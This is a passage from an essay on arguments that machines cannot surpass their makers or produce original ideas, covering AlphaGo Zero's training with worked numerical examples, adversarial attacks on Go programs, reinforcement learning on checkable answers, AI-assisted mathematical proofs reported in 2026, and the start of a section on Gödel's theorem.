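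Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy put Perez's sentence in a footnote and call it relevant to "many skeptical arguments". The footnote belongs to a passage, under their impossibility heading, about whether machine intelligence could keep growing exponentially. AlphaGo Zero can't settle that question because Go is a finite game, which limits how well anyone can play it. The program is much better evidence against Lovelace's objection.

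There was already evidence against the objection by the 1990s. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro wrote at IBM. It learned by playing against itself, and its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by a single point. For some opening rolls, it chose a move that experts had thought inferior. Experts later agreed with its choice, and the move is now standard.

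A defender of the objection could reply that people had still supplied much of the knowledge. Deep Blue's engineers drew on centuries of chess wisdom, as Quanta Magazine (2018) points out, and the original AlphaGo started from human games. Even the earlier programs that learned by self-play generally relied on people to pick out the important features of a position, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, October 2017). That paper introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to learn from and no list of features.

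### How the program chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero receives a position as seventeen 19-by-19 grids of ones and zeros. Eight grids show the stones of the player about to move, one for the current position and one for each of the previous seven. Another eight show the same for the opponent, and the last shows which colour is to move. The program needs the history because Go forbids certain repetitions, and it needs the colour because White gets extra points for moving second.

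A neural network turns these grids into two outputs:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here s is the position, and θ stands for all the numbers in the network that training can adjust. The output p is a quick guess about which moves are worth considering, given as 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The output v is a forecast of the result for the player about to move, from 1 for a seemingly certain win to −1 for a seemingly certain loss. Before training, the numbers in θ are random, so both outputs are useless.

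The program could simply play the move with the highest probability, but it looks ahead first, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It makes many trial runs from the current position. In each one it follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, and the network evaluates that position. The program then uses this value to update its average for every move that led there. At each step of a trial, it picks the move a with the highest score:

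$$Q(a) + k\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average value of the positions the program has reached by playing a, or zero if it hasn't tried a yet. P(a) is the probability the network gives to a. N(a) is the number of times the program has tried a, N is the total number of tries for all the moves available at that point, and k is a constant. The second part of the score is large for a move that has a high probability and few tries, and it shrinks as the program tries the move more often. So the search begins with the moves the network rates as most probable and gradually comes to depend on their average values.

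During training, the program ran 1,600 trials before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then turned the number of times it had tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and used these to choose its move.

### One position worked by hand

Suppose there are only two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. Suppose also that whenever the search tries A, the network values the resulting position at −0.2 for the player who is choosing, and whenever it tries B, at 0.4. (These numbers are invented. In a real search, the values change as the program looks further ahead.) A is like a capture that looks tempting until the player imagines the board afterwards. With k set to 1, the first ten trials go like this:

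| Trial | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (tie, so the network's favourite) |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | B |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.61 | B |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.57 | B |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | B |
| 6 | 0.58 | 0.53 | A |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.55 | B |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0.53 | B |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.52 | B |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | B |

At the sixth trial, for example, the program has tried A once and B four times, so A's score is −0.2 + 0.7 × √5 / 2, or 0.58. The program goes back to A because it has tried A so little, gets another poor result, and returns to B.

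In ten trials, the program has tried A twice and B eight times, so the search probabilities π are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The network had started with 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the program shifted towards B without anyone telling it that B was better.

The program plays the rest of the game in the same way, choosing the moves for both sides. At the end, the rules determine the winner, and the program records the result as z, which is 1 for positions where the player to move went on to win and −1 where that player lost. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

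$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. If the network forecast 0.1 for this position and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The second term measures how badly the network's move probabilities fit those from the search. In this example, it is −(0.2 × log 0.7 + 0.8 × log 0.3), or 1.03. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in θ, multiplied by a small constant c (0.0001 in the paper). It penalises large numbers, which the network could otherwise use to memorise individual positions.

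To see the network learn from the search, it helps to know that it gives each move a raw score x and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{x_A}}{e^{x_A} + e^{x_B}}$$

Raw scores of 0.85 for A and 0 for B give the original 0.7 and 0.3. The direction that reduces the second term fastest is to change each raw score in proportion to π − p, which is −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. A full step of that size brings the scores to 0.35 and 0.5, and the probabilities to 0.46 and 0.54. The network now prefers B before any search, and the second term has fallen from 1.03 to 0.65. (Its minimum is 0.50, which it reaches when p equals π.)

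AlphaGo Zero's actual updates changed the numbers in θ rather than the raw scores, in much smaller steps. Each update averaged over 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it replaced that network in generating new games.

The next time a similar position occurs, the search starts with a better guess and can use its trials to explore other possibilities. It then produces better probabilities for the network to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

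The search relies on the network's values and the network learns from the search, but the process is not circular, because games end and the program can score finished positions exactly. Close to the end of a game, the trials reach these positions. The network first learns to recognise positions that are nearly won, then positions that lead to them, so information about who wins spreads back towards the opening.

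### Two training runs and two matches

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch, and other accounts sometimes mix up the results.

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Size of network | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
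| Opponent | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, for instance, gives the score against AlphaGo Master as 100 to 0. The difference matters because AlphaGo Master was the harder opponent and the more informative comparison. It used the same learning method and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used features designed by people. AlphaGo Lee was an older design that differed in several other ways, so the 100–0 result against it doesn't show how much the use of human games affected the score.

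AlphaGo Zero played its matches on one machine with four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Training AlphaGo Zero took far more hardware, including 64 graphics processors just for adjusting the network.

The team also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players, using amateur games from an online server. On professional games, the imitator predicted the human move 54% of the time, and the self-taught network from the shorter run 49%. But the self-taught program beat the imitator within its first day of training. Stronger human games might have made a stronger imitator, so the result doesn't settle how useful human data can be, but it does show that a program can match human moves less often and still play better.

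What the program learned during training is also evidence against the idea that it was replaying human knowledge. It discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, favoured some of them for a while, and then dropped them for variations that people didn't know. It was slow to learn ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board that beginners learn in their first lessons.

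Looking ahead was still essential to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The full program from the longer training run was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing its first guess without looking ahead, was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

Fan Hui co-wrote the AlphaGo Zero paper. Nobody on the team could have written down what the program learned, and neither could Lee Sedol. The stronger reading of Lovelace's remark is therefore false.

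Some people answer that the credit still belongs to the programmers. Canaan and colleagues recount that when journalists asked about a famous move by the original AlphaGo, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan attributed it to clever programming. Kaplan may be right about the credit, but who deserves it doesn't affect what a program can do.

### Whose experience did it exceed?

The mistake in Perez's sentence is the phrase "one's own experience". AlphaGo Zero went beyond its makers' experience by getting an enormous amount of its own. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said that its roughly 5 million training games were "vastly more" than Lee Sedol had played to become a champion. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many, so the program learned slowly relative to the number of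 games it played.

Perez does have a point, though. Each new network learned from games between earlier networks that were mostly weaker, and the series still got stronger. A learner can therefore become better than all the examples it learns from, as long as something else shows which moves were good, as the search and the final score did in AlphaGo Zero. The apprentice in the earlier comparison could also become better than the examples by experimenting in the evenings and seeing what worked.

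DeepMind had made it unusually easy to see what worked. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they gave the program:

- It had the complete rules, so it could work out exactly what position any sequence of moves would lead to.
- It had a scoring method that gave a definite winner even if a game stopped before the players had settled the borders of their territory.
- Its network matched the grid of the board.
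- It could use the fact that turning a position round or reflecting it makes no difference to who is winning.

The psychologist Gary Marcus thought this was too much for a program that, according to DeepMind, had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes the ability to think as a function of four things:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

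The letters stand for built-in algorithms (a), built-in ways of representing things (r), built-in knowledge (k) and experience (e). For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be tiny. In AlphaGo Zero, a includes tree search, r includes the board and the rules, and k arguably includes the symmetry of the board. The program didn't learn any of these. Its network also had convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector all over the board, so what the network learns about a shape in one place also applies elsewhere. Marcus concluded that the program illustrates "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

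He added that people are more flexible in many ways. A person can learn the rules of a new game in minutes, play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or say whether there are more black stones than white. AlphaGo Zero could do none of this without more work by its programmers.

Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, but neither his list nor DeepMind's includes any advice about where to play. The program could make any legal move, including filling in the empty points that keep its own stones alive, a blunder that all earlier programs had ruled out in advance. It started with the rules and a way to look ahead, which every beginner also has.

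Marcus wants engineers to build more into their programs, such as ways of representing objects, places and causes. This assumes that they can, so his argument doesn't support the idea that some part of intelligence is human-only either.

DeepMind's next programs needed less human help. AlphaZero used nearly the same method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but without turning the board round, which doesn't work in chess. According to The Ringer (2018), it won 28, drew 72 and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program. It was still given the rules of each game and trained separately for each.

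MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, kept the tree search but no longer used the rules of the game in it. Instead, it learned to predict what mattered about the consequences of a move, though it still found out from the game itself which moves were legal and what the outcomes were. It roughly matched AlphaZero at the three board games and did better than earlier programs on a standard set of Atari video games. Marcus had expected a system that could handle both kinds of game to need more built-in machinery than one built for either kind alone.

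### Outside the board

It is harder to say how far the result extends beyond Go. A program that has the rules of Go can simulate the game perfectly and play out millions of games. In the same Axios article, Domingos contrasted this with a busy street, where a self-driving car has to deal with unpredictable pedestrians and ambiguous shadows. Chiang's remark about scrambled eggs, from the year AlphaGo Zero appeared, illustrates the same difference, because there is no rulebook from which a program could compute what an egg will do when it hits the edge of a pan.

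Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* points out that engineers can build simulators of kitchens and streets but need a great deal of real-world data to make them accurate. In the 1990s, Tesauro similarly named robot control and financial trading as possible uses for TD-Gammon's method, but cautioned that data would be scarce and that there would be no reliable way to compute what happens next.

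Chiang (2021) also makes a more general argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, against the idea that a machine could repeatedly improve its own intelligence until it far surpassed people. His example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A programmer writes a better compiler and uses the old one to translate it. The new compiler produces fast programs but is itself slow, because the old one produced it. The programmer then has the new compiler translate its own code, which produces a fast version. Repeating this produces an identical copy, so the improvement stops after one step.

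AlphaGo Zero kept improving for weeks because each round of self-play produced new games with new results, whereas the compiler in Chiang's example gets the same code every time. Chiang's example shows that feeding a program its own output is not enough by itself, but a program can keep improving this way if each round also brings new results, as AlphaGo Zero did.

Chiang also argues that a machine as able as an average programmer would probably not make major breakthroughs even if it worked alone for the equivalent of a hundred years, since people innovate by building on one another's work. But AlphaGo Zero, working alone, rediscovered in days much of what Go players had built up together over centuries. Chiang can fairly answer that Go is a special case, since he asks for reasons to believe in unlimited improvement at everything "besides citing examples of optimization for specialized tasks".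 He thinks proponents of a runaway improvement in machine intelligence haven't given good reasons to expect it, though he doesn't think anyone could prove it impossible.

One of those proponents is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence. Years earlier, he had debated the question with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought one project might suddenly pull far ahead of the rest, an event he called "foom". Hanson expected slower progress spread over many companies, because he thought AI would depend on a great deal of specialised knowledge, which takes time to accumulate.

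In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. He argued that human knowledge of Go was the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson had in mind, and that DeepMind had discarded it all and got a better player. A single laboratory had done this with a simpler design than before, and within about two years Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it.

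Hanson replied that large jumps happen in many industries but are rare, and that most progress comes from many small improvements. He thought one capable system that relied mainly on one simple tool was weak evidence of how complicated a system must be to do many things well, and he wanted evidence from systems with that broader ability.

Language models are now good at many things, and they come from a fairly uniform training method, as Yudkowsky might have hoped. But they learned from an immense amount of human writing, so accumulated human knowledge mattered a great deal, as Hanson said. The two disagreed about how fast machines would improve and who would build them, but neither thought that any part of intelligence was impossible for a machine.

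### Losing to odd strategies

Self-play has a weakness that took several years to become apparent. A program that learns from its own games learns about the positions those games reach, and Go has far more positions than the program can visit.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a freely available program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned mainly by playing itself. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It found what they call the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't seem to detect the danger until it can no longer save the ring.

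The attack could still beat KataGo even when KataGo looked ahead at up to ten million positions before each move, thousands of times more than AlphaGo Zero did in training. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs. DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so outsiders could not try the attack on it, but closely related programs were vulnerable.

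KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A new cyclic attacker won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023. The developer trained KataGo on positions from that attacker too, and the researchers produced another, which won 56% of its games against a version from May 2024 that was searching much more deeply. The win rates were lower than those against the original KataGo, so the extra training probably helped. But it did not remove the weakness, which appears in positions that the researchers describe as easy for a human to play correctly.

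In April 2019, an OpenAI program trained by self-play beat the world champions at Dota 2, a team video game in which players can't see everything their opponents do. Marcus had stressed that in Go both players can see the whole position, so the win was some evidence that self-play also works with hidden information. The program had advantages, such as direct access to figures that a human has to click to see, and it could play only some of the game's characters. According to Canaan and colleagues, it then won 99.4% of its competitive games against the public over four days, but one team beat it ten times in a row. The AI researcher Mike Cook had warned that the program could fail in situations that had never come up in self-play.

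These failures give some support to the idea that a system's abilities depend on its experience. KataGo is superhuman in the positions that strong players normally reach but worse than a competent amateur in some others, and an average win rate doesn't show the difference. People have blind spots too, but a human professional would notice after losing to the same trick several times.

The Go attack doesn't support Lovelace's objection, however, because it took a program to find the attack, and the human expert who later beat the superhuman programs had learned how from a machine.

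### What is left of the claim

The objection covers every possible program, so a counterexample from a single board game is enough to refute it. The engineers at DeepMind knew how to order a computer to learn Go, but they didn't need to know how to play it as well as the computer eventually did. The claim that a learning program can never surpass the people it learns from is also false, because it can do so if it has a source of correction that doesn't depend on them.

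Machines may still be unable to do this where there is no reliable score. A few lines of code can determine who has won a game of Go, and verifiers can check answers to some problems in mathematics and software. But feedback on many important tasks is slow or uncertain. A new medicine can take years of trials, and a diplomat may never find out whether a different letter would have prevented a war. Anyone who expects machines to master such work the way AlphaGo Zero mastered Go needs to explain what would replace the final score.

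## The claim that original ideas are beyond machines

AlphaGo Zero found moves that nobody had taught it, but the rules of Go determine which moves are available. Scientists rarely have a fixed set of options to choose from. A doctor with a puzzling patient, for example, has to think of possible explanations before testing any of them. Erik Larson and David Deutsch both think that machines can't come up with explanations in this way, and they argue more carefully than people who simply say that computers can't be creative.

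### Guesses and explanations

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Larson builds on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference and illustrated them with beans. In deduction, someone who knows that all the beans in a bag are white and that these beans came from the bag concludes that these beans are white. In induction, someone draws a handful from the bag, finds that they are all white, and concludes that probably all the beans in the bag are white. Someone who sees white beans on a table near a bag of white beans may guess that the beans came from the bag. Peirce called this abduction, and he thought every new hypothesis starts this way.

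Larson argues that older, rule-based programs do deduction and machine learning does induction, but neither can do abduction, which means inferring a plausible explanation for an observation. Endless hypotheses fit any observation, and neither rules nor frequencies pick out the few worth considering. People make these inferences all the time, even to follow a conversation, so Larson concludes that general intelligence needs something nobody knows how to program. Larson doesn't call it impossible in principle, and treats the future of AI as an open scientific question.

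A machine built by known methods would refute this claim if it regularly produced good new hypotheses without being given a list to choose from. A program that picks the most likely disease from a list wouldn't count, because its makers came up with the possible diagnoses.

Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, argues in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012) that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain. He therefore doesn't claim that intelligence is human-only. He thinks that programs lack the ability to create explanations, and that extrapolating from data can't supply it. For example, he had seen calendars on thousands of days when the year always began with 19, but he wasn't surprised when it began with 20, because he had an explanation of how calendars work. He also wrote that nobody could give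 a program this ability by specifying or testing its outputs.

In a public conversation in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether a future model would convince him if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch said it would.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose training was close to a direct test of whether checking outputs can produce reasoning. The company started with a language model that had only learned to predict text, then trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without giving it any worked solutions to imitate.

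For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, each with its reasoning. A simple program scores them. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. (The model also got a reward for setting out its reasoning in the right format.) The training procedure then compares each answer's score r with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

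Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, scoring 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the first answer a value of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The procedure adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make every fragment of the first answer a little more likely and every fragment of the others a little less likely, then moves on to the next problem.

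DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Its average score rose from 15.6% before this training to 71.0% after. When the model answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. A later version of the paper, in *Nature*, reports a single-answer score of 77.9%. During training the model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches without being told to. Other researchers found that the model already did this occasionally before the training.

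If all four answers are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the formula gives each answer a value of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This suggests that the training can only strengthen what the model already does sometimes.

### Does the training add ability?

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many tries at each problem, before and after this kind of training, and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent try, then

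$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model with a 2% chance of success per try will probably fail on any one try, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%.

An invented example with two problems, A and B, shows how training could improve a model by one measure and make it worse by the other:

| | Chance on A, per try | Chance on B, per try | Average with 1 try | Average with 100 tries |
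|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained versions did better with a few tries, but the originals overtook them as the number of tries grew. In one test of 30 competition problems, with 1,024 tries at each, 19 were solved by both versions, four by the original alone, and none by the trained version alone. They concluded that the training made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, but somewhat narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

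One reply is that some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once. Yue and colleagues had read some of the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answer, the trained version did better on these competitions at every number of tries.

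Other researchers looked for problems that the original model never solved. A team at the chip company Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on more varied problems, and it learned to solve some puzzles that it had previously failed no matter how many tries it got. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented functions that rearrange strings of letters, so that no training text could have contained them. They taught a model the functions one at a time, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of two. The model then handled longer combinations that it had never seen.

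In a controlled study from December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue found that reinforcement learning added real ability when the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do, and otherwise mostly made it more reliable.

The distinction between ability and reliability also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.9<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>46</sup>, so nobody would ever see it succeed. If training raises the figure to 99.9% per step, the chance is 37%. This is only a sketch, because real proofs have more than one route and allow for corrections. One could still say that the model had the ability all along, but only in the sense that someone typing at random has it too.

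### Three problems solved in autumn 2026

Unsolved problems are a better test of original ideas than competition problems, which are a poor test because their answers are known. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to OpenAI, the model was a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem in particular.

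Three later results concern some of the best-known questions in mathematics. Each proof has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the definitions and earlier steps. Lean can't check that the theorem is the one people had in mind, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

The **local smoothing conjecture** of 1991 holds that extreme focusing of waves is always brief, so that at a typical moment there is far less of it than in the worst case. People posed the problem, and three mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019, as 杨 (2026) recounts in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. An OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on October 18, 2026, and the Lean version was ready the next day. The key was a new auxiliary equation, according to 张 (2026) in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. The company asked outside experts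 how to release the result, then published both the proof and the Lean version. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding.

The **invariant subspace problem** concerns operators, rules that move the points of a space in a regular way. If a rule stretches a flat sheet of rubber sideways from its centre, most points move, but a horizontal line through the centre is still the same line. The question was whether every such rule on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, like ordinary space) must leave some smaller part in place like this, apart from the single point at the centre. The answer is no, because an internal Claude model at Anthropic constructed a rule that leaves no such part in place. The company published the proof on December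 2. It is five pages long, according to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*.

Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through three independent checking programs. They also unpacked every definition to make sure the theorem was about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples for a broader class of spaces.

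The **Riemann hypothesis** of 1859 sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. People did more of the work on this one. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search, starting in a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written in the language, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). The day after the announcement, independent mathematicians reported that several checkers had accepted the proof, and two organisations that look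 after Lean and its main library endorsed it as a proof of the classical conjecture.

The first two results are strong evidence against Larson's claim. Checking a proof is deduction, but the statement of the local smoothing conjecture does not specify which auxiliary equation to try, and the number of candidates is unlimited. Somebody has to suspect that a certain equation would make the result follow, which is very much what Peirce meant by abduction. Larson could answer that a guess inside mathematics is different from a guess about what is causing a fever. He could also say that the companies have not published their full methods and may have found a missing ingredient, but that would mean the ingredient can be programmed.

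Deutsch's test is harder to pass because he asked for an explanation, and the Riemann proof explains very little. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers and gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" of more than 250,000 pages. The invariant subspace proof is much better, since it is five pages long and people can read it. But mathematicians picked out all three questions decades ago or more, and none of the models chose its problem because it found the problem interesting. Knowing which questions are worth asking is a large part of originality. In a research roundup, Anthropic (2026) similarly says that AI evaluations will have to move from solving problems to generating the questions.

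### Could the models have copied the answers?

A language model learns from existing text, so if nobody had already proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, the model can't have reproduced a proof from memory. With the invariant subspace problem, copying could even have led to a wrong answer. In 2023 the mathematician Per Enflo, who had found the first counterexample for the broader class of spaces, posted a paper arguing that the answer was yes in Hilbert spaces.

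The models may still have copied parts of their proofs. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, who helped examine the Erdős disproof, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that there were "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited", and that a human who knew of them and didn't credit them would be guilty of malpractice. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* says that a passage in another of the company's proofs closely resembles one in an uncited 2016 paper, which the company's models had surely seen in training.

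A more serious dispute concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous problem about these equations, at a cost of millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related research with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the direction from their work. If it had, people supplied an important part of the idea, though not the proof.

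A defender of the claim can say that the models only recombine old ideas, but much of human mathematics does that too. To maintain the claim, the defender would need to say what kind of originality goes beyond recombination, and to do so before seeing the models' next proof.

The famous results also make the model's success rate look higher than it is. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the 372 results that OpenAI released on October 6. The model had tried about 4,000 open problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions, and another 27% covered special cases. Only 42% had complete Lean proofs, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14 others. But each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which is evidence against the idea that the model succeeded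 by sheer number of tries.

### When no program can check the answer

A verifier makes a low success rate useful. If a model has a 2% chance of proving a theorem, its makers can run it 100 times and use the proof checker Lean to reject the failures. Without a verifier, they have about 98 bad answers and two good ones, and someone has to tell them apart. The lack of a verifier also makes training difficult, because there is nothing to score the model's answers.

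In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that most evidence about whether it could automate AI research comes from tasks where a program can score the result. Researchers also have to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, and notice when an approach has failed.

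Controlled studies give this claim some support. In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford had experts judge research ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel. The following year, the Stanford team randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. When other experts reviewed the finished projects, the scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. Ideas that don't work can look original because nobody has pursued them.

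In a larger study, published in *Scientific Reports* in January 2026, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people. One task was to name ten words as different from one another as possible. The best models beat the average person but not the average of the more creative half. The models are now old. The task is also a weak test of Deutsch's kind of creativity, because a short program with a table of word meanings could do very well at it.

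The closest test of original research so far is Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections, and 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality.

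Both original authors said that the agents' candidate ideas were similar to their own first approaches, so the agents did not fail for lack of hypotheses. This counts against Larson, since nobody had given the agents a list of hypotheses. But they dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed course afterwards, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. They handled all the engineering, which most of the researchers surveyed beforehand had not expected.

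Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but stronger models have come out since. The study covers only one point in time, so it can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues base that part of their claim on how fast progress has been on verifiable tasks.

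Agents can complete some tasks outside benchmarks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with one human intervention, which was avoidable. The task was messy, but the agent could tell whether the store had accepted the app.

Developers might one day use AI reviewers in place of a score to train better AI researchers, much as DeepSeek used known answers, if those reviewers can tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get reviews from other AI systems, which raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both papers were bad, however, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate in this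 experiment.

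## Gödel's theorem and the claim that no program can match a mathematician

Proponents of the mathematical objection, which Turing discussed in 1950, hold that for any program, there is a truth that the program can't prove and a mathematician can recognise. They rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A program that proves a famous conjecture refutes the claim that programs can't find new proofs, but it doesn't refute this objection, which is compatible with programs proving a great deal.

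### A sentence that a system cannot prove

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones, all exact enough for a machine to check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel found a way to make statements about numbers double as statements about proofs. He gave each symbol a number, then combined these so that each formula had a number of its own. Suppose the symbol 0 gets the number 1 and the symbol = gets the number 2. The formula 0 = 0 then becomes

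$$2^1 \times 3^2 \times 5^1 = 90$$

Anyone can recover the formula by factoring 90 into primes. Proofs are numbered in a similar way, so "this is a proof of that formula" becomes a claim about how two numbers are related, which a system that includes arithmetic can express.

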